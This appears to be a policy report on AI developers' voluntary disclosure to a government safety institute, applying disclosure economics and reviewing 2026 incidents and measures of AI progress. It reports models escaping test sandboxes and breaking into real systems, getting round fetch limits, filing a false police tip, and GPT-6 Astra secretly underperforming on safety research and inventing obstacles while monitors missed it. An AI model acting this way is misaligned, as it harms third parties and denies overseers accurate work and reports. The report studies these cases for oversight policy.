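Developers have benefited from most of what they have shown AISI, because its testers helped them fix their safeguards. But a government also needs to hear about dangerous test results, break-ins and models that quietly stop doing what their developers ask, all of which are more damaging to report. Economists' work on when sellers voluntarily reveal bad news helps explain what AI developers have disclosed.

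### Why silence should look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that sellers may reveal everything they know even when no law requires it, if buyers are suspicious of sellers who stay silent. For example, a restaurant with the top hygiene rating displays it in the window. Customers assume that a restaurant displaying no rating has a lower one, so a restaurant with the second-highest rating displays it too, to keep customers from assuming something worse. The same reasoning applies to every rating except the lowest, which a restaurant gains nothing by displaying.

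Suppose every AI developer has measured the safety of its model on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie, and it wants people to think its model is as safe as possible. If everyone stays silent, people's best guess about any model is the average, 50, so every developer that scores above 50 gains by publishing. That leaves the silent developers with scores between 0 and 50, so the best guess about them falls to 25. Then those above 25 publish and the guess falls to 12.5, and this continues until every developer with a score above zero has published.

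Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, developers would volunteer even their bad results, and AISI would hardly need legal powers. It works imperfectly for restaurants. In England, where displaying food hygiene ratings is optional, those with poor ratings are much less likely to display them. Wales made display compulsory in 2013.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. Say that publishing costs an AI developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the evidence behind the score would help a rival. A developer with score t then gets t − 10 if it publishes. If everyone below t stays silent, their average score is t/2, so that is what people will think of a developer that says nothing. The developer on the borderline does equally well either way:

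t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

Developers that score below 20 stay silent. A developer that scores 15 would be left with 5 if it published, so it does better by letting people assume it scores 10. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so half the developers would stay silent at a cost of 25, and all of them would at a cost of 50.

In this example, people know that the silent developers are the worst and correctly guess their average score. That may be enough for a customer, who can buy from another developer. It is much less useful to AISI, which needs to know whether a particular model scores 2 or 18 and what is wrong with it.

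### When a developer may have nothing to disclose

A seller may also stay silent because it has no information to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers are in this position and can't prove it, unravelling fails even when disclosure is free.

Imagine 100 developers, of which 50 have run the safety test and 50 haven't. The untested models average 50. Among the developers with results, t/2 of them score below t, and their average is also t/2. If they stay silent, people will judge all the silent developers by their combined average. The borderline developer is the one whose own score equals it:

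(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2) = t, so t ≈ 41.

About 21 developers with poor results can therefore hide among the 50 that have none. Only 29 of the 100 publish anything.

If a developer reports no AI incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it had none, failed to look, or found several and kept quiet. A refusal to disclose is also less informative when there is an innocent explanation for it. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, but this looks less bad because Washington had reportedly asked American developers to hold back their new models.

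### How to get bad results disclosed

The government could lower the cost of disclosure by promising confidentiality. If that cut the cost from 10 to 2 and changed nothing else, only developers that scored below 4 would stay silent. But confidentiality also reduces the reward, because customers and investors never see the result. Suppose the good opinion of officials is worth only a fifth as much to the developer as that of everybody. The borderline score t then satisfies t/5 − 2 = t/10, so it returns to 20. Confidentiality therefore works best when developers have a reason to care what officials think of them, such as government contracts or the prospect of regulation.

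Independent testing makes it harder for a developer to pretend that it has no result. If people knew that nine in ten developers had a result, the borderline in Dye's version would fall from 41 to about 24, and if they knew that all of them did, it would fall to zero. AISI could achieve some of this by publishing which models it has tested and when, even if it kept the results confidential. Journalists and customers would then know which developers had results, and could ask why they hadn't published them.

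The government could also penalise silence. In the version where disclosure costs 10, a penalty of 5 for staying silent would lower the borderline from 20 to 10, and a penalty of 10 would induce everyone to disclose. Instead of imposing a fine, ministers could refuse to buy a model that AISI hadn't tested, or ask for the precautions they would want if it had failed. Penalising silence is harsher on a developer that really has no result. If disclosure were free and half the developers had no result, a penalty of 10 on all silence would lower the borderline only from 41 to 32, and the 50 with no result would all incur it. The penalty would be fairer if developers had to run the test.

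### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers can't lie. In practice, a company can tell the truth and still mislead by choosing an easy test or stopping before it finds anything. A single score also leaves out a lot. A company might publish excellent results from biological weapons tests and nothing about hacking, and readers might not notice the gap.

Unravelling depends on an audience that is suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people weren't suspicious enough, and players with poor scores profited by withholding them. AISI's specialists should be better at interpreting silence than students in a laboratory, but most of a developer's customers probably won't be.

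The model also assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same for every developer, whatever its score. A very bad result might lead to a delayed launch or an investigation, so disclosing the worst results probably does a developer the most harm. If so, these numbers understate how often developers with the worst results stay silent. But the model covers a single decision, whereas developers deal with AISI and with each other for years. A company that expects its results to be found out eventually has more reason to disclose them now.

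### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had drawn up. These included promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, and share information about risks with governments and each other. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

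The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The answers fit the economists' model quite well. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since capabilities help sell a model. Only five companies reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

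Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no marks in the first and full marks in the second. Both figures are low, but some companies may have had good reason to say little, since details of their security could help a thief.

These scores measure published evidence, so they don't show how many promises companies broke. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have briefed officials every week and received no points for it. Several of the low scorers also develop few models of their own, so some of the promises barely applied to them. By contrast, companies with no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images.

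The study is better evidence that the White House wrote promises nobody could check. Wang and colleagues say it set up no way to monitor the companies, and that some of the wording was very vague, such as a commitment to "advance privacy". Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers thought the commitment called for sharing more than what was already public. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they have done about each part of it. The Dumfries House Principles would be a good place to start this reporting.

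### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) measures how much 13 companies tell the public, whether or not they promised to. It scores them on 100 questions about the data and computing power behind each company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The companies saw their draft scores and had a chance to correct them, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

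The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Over the year, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

Some of this decline came from changes to the index. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. Participation also fell, from fourteen companies preparing reports for the 2024 edition to seven in 2025. Anthropic did not prepare one in 2025, so the team relied on public information about the company. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so part of any company's fall in score may reflect less effort on the questionnaire rather than new secrecy about its models.

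But the drop in participation is itself a form of nondisclosure, and a few companies stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three out of 34 on the resources behind their models, which include computing power. AISI would need some of this information to anticipate the next training run.

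Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle for transparency. If unravelling worked, the better developers would have disclosed more to stand out, and the rest would have had to follow. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The most transparent companies sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. IBM also has less to lose by being open than OpenAI does, because rivals at the frontier have less to learn from IBM's training methods. Either explanation would fit the model.

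The two studies share some authors and a method, so they aren't fully independent. Neither can show what companies told governments in confidence.

### The chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme in which members of their trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. The association required members to take part, but in the programme's early years nobody punished them for failing to follow the codes.

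King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared the pollution of members and non-members in the programme's first years. Members improved no faster than comparable companies outside the programme, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions", because some companies will take advantage of a reputation others have earned.

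They could check the companies' voluntary promises against compulsory data because a 1986 law required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. No such data exist for AI, so Wang and colleagues had to judge developers by what developers chose to publish. If a company said nothing, they would have had little way to tell whether it had done well or badly.

The programme later became stricter. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Lenox acknowledged that the whole industry was getting cleaner, which he attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that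 the successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check that members comply.

The comparison with the chemical industry probably makes voluntary AI disclosure look a little worse than it is. An obscure chemical company could rely on its industry's reputation and avoid scrutiny, while journalists follow OpenAI and Anthropic closely. But it is much easier to measure the chemicals leaving a factory than to find out what an AI agent did inside a company's test environment.

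### How quickly companies reported the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the victim reported it. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. Five days later, OpenAI and Hugging Face jointly confirmed that the attack had come from OpenAI's models during a test. OpenAI acknowledged its role fairly quickly, but it had little to gain from staying silent once Hugging Face was investigating.

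Anthropic's disclosure nine days later is better evidence of candour. After reading OpenAI's statement, the company searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded and ran.

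Two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. It could plausibly have kept the incidents quiet for some time. Instead, it published within a week of finding them and included embarrassing details, such as Claude Opus 4.7 continuing an attack after recognising that its target was real.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

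The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

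| | Break-ins during cyber tests | False tip to police |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | April onwards | 18 July |
| When Anthropic found it | 24 July | 28 September |
| When Anthropic told those affected | 27 July | 7 October |
| When Anthropic published | 30 July | 9 October |

In July, Anthropic contacted the organisations on the next working day after identifying the incidents. In the autumn, it took seven working days to tell the police about a false witness statement in a murder inquiry. It was checking several other cases at the time, which may explain the difference, but the statement seems urgent enough that Anthropic should have phoned the police sooner.

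The police waited 81 days, and for the first 72 nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, while the record sat unread in the company's logs. A rule requiring developers to report an incident within four working days would have led to the call only five days sooner, whereas better monitoring could have saved much more time.

Anthropic had already begun to improve its monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, and a search of recent test records for escapes by unreleased models. The search found that models had used several misconfigurations, none of which led to a break-in outside the test environment. It might not have caught a released model filling in an ordinary web form.

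Besides the tip, Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency and briefed the White House, but did not publicly name the organisations, partly at their request. The company's July post describes contacting the victims and its testing partner but doesn't mention telling any government.

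Developers also seem to disclose more readily after a rival has done so. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's statement, although the earliest break-ins dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic revealed on 1 September that it had also temporarily paused some training. The economists' model could explain this pattern, because once one developer admits to an incident, people suspect that others have had them too, and staying silent becomes less comfortable. If so, AISI has most to gain from persuading the first company to disclose.

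### Admissions against interest

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, is probably the most striking voluntary disclosure of the year. OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

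Admitting this risked customers' trust, because they might reasonably wonder what else Astra deliberately does badly. OpenAI also reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that the gap had grown during training. It said it hadn't found the exact cause, though companies usually prefer to announce a problem together with its solution.

OpenAI said in mitigation that the poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Astra was also already on sale, so outside researchers could have run a similar comparison, and OpenAI may have preferred to publish the finding before somebody else did. That would still be good news for AISI, because it would mean that outside testing makes developers more candid.

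On 20 July, the day before OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed problems with an unreleased model that outsiders could not test. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that when staff used the model for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI stopped staff from using it, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is the sort of information about internal deployment that AISI most lacks. But OpenAI published it after making the fixes, and presented it as support for its practice of releasing models gradually and learning from their use.

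Even a candid developer may not know about some failures. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model escaped its closed test environment to submit its finished work to a public project. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the company learned of such escapes because the models reported what they had done. A model that escaped for another reason and did not report it might never appear in a disclosure.

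These admissions show that developers sometimes publish damaging findings when no law requires it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such findings there were, so the admissions don't show how often developers withhold them. In the model where disclosure costs 10, the published scores average 60 and the hidden ones average 10. Real disclosures may follow the same pattern, in which case the bad news companies publish is milder than what they withhold. A company can also be open about one subject and guarded about another. Anthropic described its models' break-ins in detail, but redacted much of METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up.

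A company's first account of an incident can also be too favourable to the company. In July, Anthropic described its break-ins as more an operational failure than an alignment failure, and compared them favourably with OpenAI's. By September, after a longer investigation, it had judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a government that relied on the July account would have focused on the wrong problem for six weeks.

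Candour also exposes a developer to scrutiny. After Anthropic's disclosures, Rep. Casar's office published an oversight letter to the company that cited its July post and added the incident AISI had reported in August. Congress is entitled to ask such questions, and a company whose models break into real organisations should expect them. But sending the same questions to every frontier developer, including those that had reported nothing, would make candour less of a disadvantage.

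## How the speed of AI progress could set what is disclosed

For developers to disclose more when progress speeds up, someone has to measure its speed. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Developers measure how well their models predict text, and they try to estimate how much AI is speeding up their own research. These measures give different estimates of how much progress has accelerated. Only developers can calculate the last two, which would give a government the earliest warning.

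### Task length

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks experts to estimate how long each of its hacking tasks would take a skilled person. It then runs models on the tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. AISI reports that this length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length would grow about 13-fold in 30 months, for example from five minutes to a little over an hour.

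AISI published that estimate in December 2025. Narayan (2026) gave a newer one in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September 2026. He said that AISI testing published in May had found a doubling time of five months since late 2024, and that recent models were substantially above even that trend.

The two estimates are not comparable enough to show that progress sped up by 60% between December and May. AISI called eight months an "estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time may already have been shorter. Narayan also referred to tasks that models could "reliably" complete, which may mean a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.

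The estimates also cover different periods. If task length doubled every ten months until November 2024 and every five months after that, it would have doubled 3.8 times between January 2023 and July 2025, or once every 7.9 months on average. Both of AISI's figures could therefore be right even if the pace did not change between December and May, because the December estimate would have averaged the faster pace since November 2024 with the slower pace before it.

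In that case, a trigger based on AISI's published doubling time would have taken effect about 18 months late. Some delay is unavoidable. If the doubling time falls from eight months to five, it takes almost eight months for task length to reach 1.5 times what the old trend predicted. Officials could easily mistake a smaller gap for noise, because the trend depends on a limited number of models and on experts' guesses about how long tasks take.

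Testers are also running out of hard tasks. METR uses a similar method for software, and can only find the limit of a model's abilities if some tasks are too hard for it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether an apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview then worked for "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic reports was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive, because somebody has to check that a week-long task really would take a skilled person a week.

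Still, AISI has more control over this measure than any other, because it writes the tasks, keeps them secret and can run them on any model it can access.

### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, on one scale. A model doesn't need to be tested on every benchmark to get a score, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Anyone with enough benchmark results can calculate the index. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

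*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. In September, Epoch AI calculated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An older Epoch list shows Gemini 3 Pro leading in November 2025 with 154. If the two scores are on exactly the same scale, the record rose by about 20 points in the following year.

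In its earlier data, Epoch AI found that the top score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's task lengths from October 2024. When Epoch AI compared four measures of capability, three had accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

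A forum post, *General capability*, questions these comparisons. It compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 may not represent the same increase in ability as the gap between 115 and 130. If the index works the same way, "twice as fast" depends partly on the statistical model that sets the size of a point. The post also argues that the index and METR's task lengths may share a measurement error, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker confirmation than it appears. These are good reasons not to make a legal duty depend on a few index points, though they matter less if a false alarm leads only to a confidential report.

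### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and the developer averages this over all the pieces. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct piece a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale.

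On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss as a basis for common limits, which each developer would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

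overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted a trend to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI more than two and a half years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one. A government planning its cyber defences would want to know which rate to expect.

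Loss also gives an early warning, because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before the later stages that turn the model into a product and long before any outside body could test that product.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, welcomed OpenAI's figures but saw problems with them. The prediction error (loss) of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Developers also divide text into pieces in different ways, and OpenAI changed its method after GPT-4, possibly without adjusting the figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. The blogger doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of text.

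That text came from OpenAI's own code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit:

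- It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
- A developer can move the number by changing how it trains a model or how it formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The Japanese site oaoage reproduces some of Kaplan's evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on AECI and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A government that tracked only loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

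Kaplan was arguing against a limit, and a company has less reason to manipulate its loss, or to switch to reinforcement learning, if a low loss only requires it to send AISI a report. But loss still misses progress from reinforcement learning, which matters just as much for disclosure. A steep fall in loss should therefore prompt a report, though a flat loss shouldn't reassure anyone. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

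Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. To make the levels comparable, AISI could keep a private collection of text, replace it regularly, and ask each developer to report its models' loss per character. Measuring per character would remove the effect of models dividing text into different tokens. Using AISI's text would also stop companies from choosing a flattering test, though they could still change their training to suit the measure.

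Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI did, and four days after Don't Worry About the Vase called on it to do so. This fits the pattern in the incident reports, where one company's disclosure made it harder for a rival to stay silent.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Officials would most like to know how much AI speeds up developers' research, since faster research now means faster progress later. They can't learn this by testing models. Anthropic itself writes that public benchmarks can't show the effect and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

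Early attempts to measure the effect went badly. METR (2026) ran controlled trials comparing software developers' work with and without AI, but the results became unreliable because developers held work back from the trials. Anthropic instead surveyed its staff and reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complained that this figure was almost the only direct public evidence of acceleration, yet Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey and it was unclear what "4x" meant.

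Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since.

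### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much better access that summer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, along with forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

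METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair headline, but it leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

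Most of the public evidence comes from AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

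METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It reported that AI working by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

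Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its rivals move faster.

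That reason is believable, because an account of which methods were working best inside Anthropic would be valuable to its competitors, and their using it would speed up the progress METR was worried about. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows what METR thinks and how much of the reasoning is missing, which is considerably more than it knows about most of what AISI receives.

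The arrangement had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. AISI's Irving had made a similar point about preserving relationships.

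### Just under two

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found that it differed from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

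The difference mattered because the company had set its own threshold at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

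The public report contained nothing false, but a reader in August would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, when the company's own best estimate had almost reached it. A rule that required proof of doubled progress would have let Anthropic wait, because METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 and more careful analysis of the public data wouldn't narrow it much. A rule that required a report as soon as a company couldn't rule out doubled progress would have applied by August at the latest. Because these estimates are so uncertain, the choice between the two rules probably matters more than the choice of measure.

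### Models that the public cannot test

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. These models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

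A measure based on released models will therefore understate the capabilities of developers' best models. It will also understate the speed of progress if the delay between internal use and release grows. If the delay stays at six months, outsiders see the right speed, but six months late. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, the internal models could then complete tasks about 2.3 times as long as the public ones.

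If the delay before release grows, public models make progress look slower than it is. Suppose the delay grows from three months to six over a year. Public models gain only nine months' worth of progress in that year, so a true doubling time of five months looks like 6.7 months. If a company stops releasing new models, its progress appears to outsiders to have stopped, even if it is speeding up internally. A developer that held a model back for good safety reasons could therefore avoid a speed trigger unintentionally.

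Anthropic's data seem to show an effect of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He argues that this reading fails once METR's chart adds the internal models. This may help to explain why, in August, Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up while Anthropic's own figures did.

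Developers can also run a model with far more computing power than customers normally pay for. AISI's work on test budgets showed that the amount of computing power changes how capable an agent looks, so even a perfect test of the public version may not show what the same model can do for the company's researchers.

### How often reports would be due

Suppose officials decide how much capability may grow between one report and the next, and call this factor *k*. If capability doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it has grown by 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting that equal to *k* gives the longest acceptable interval:

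*t* = *D* × log₂(*k*)

For *k* = 1.5, log₂(*k*) is about 0.585. The table gives the interval in months for three values of *k*. The first two doubling times are AISI's, and 2.5 months would be the doubling time if the pace doubled again.

| Growth allowed between reports | Doubling time of 8 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
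| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |

With a doubling time of five months, quarterly reports are about right if officials can accept growth by a factor of 1.5 between reports. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and six months would allow growth by a factor of 2.3.

Officials who get the doubling time wrong will get the reporting interval wrong too. Suppose they believe capability doubles every eight months and ask for reports every 4.7 months. If it actually doubles every five months, it will grow by a factor of 1.9 between reports, and if it doubles every 2.5 months, by a factor of 3.7. Guessing too short a doubling time only produces some unnecessary reports, so officials should choose a figure towards the short end of the plausible range.

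The formula needs a measure with a doubling time, which the Epoch index doesn't have. Because the index is in points, officials could instead ask for a report each time the best score might have risen by five points. That would mean a report every 4.3 months if the best score rises 14 points a year, and every 2.1 months at twice that pace.

AISI also needs time to use what it receives. Its three tiers of testing took five to seven weeks in 2024. With a doubling time of 2.5 months and *k* = 1.5, the next report would arrive after about six weeks, around when AISI finished testing the model in the previous report. At that pace AISI would have to rely more on the developers' own results, or test their models continuously.

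The formula doesn't determine what *k* should be. An increase in task length from one hour to 90 minutes might make no difference to a hospital's security, while an increase from ten hours to fifteen might let a model complete a whole attack. Officials would have to choose *k* based on how long defenders need to prepare, and lower it as models approached an ability they feared.

### Who could judge the speed

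| Measure | Released models | Unreleased models |
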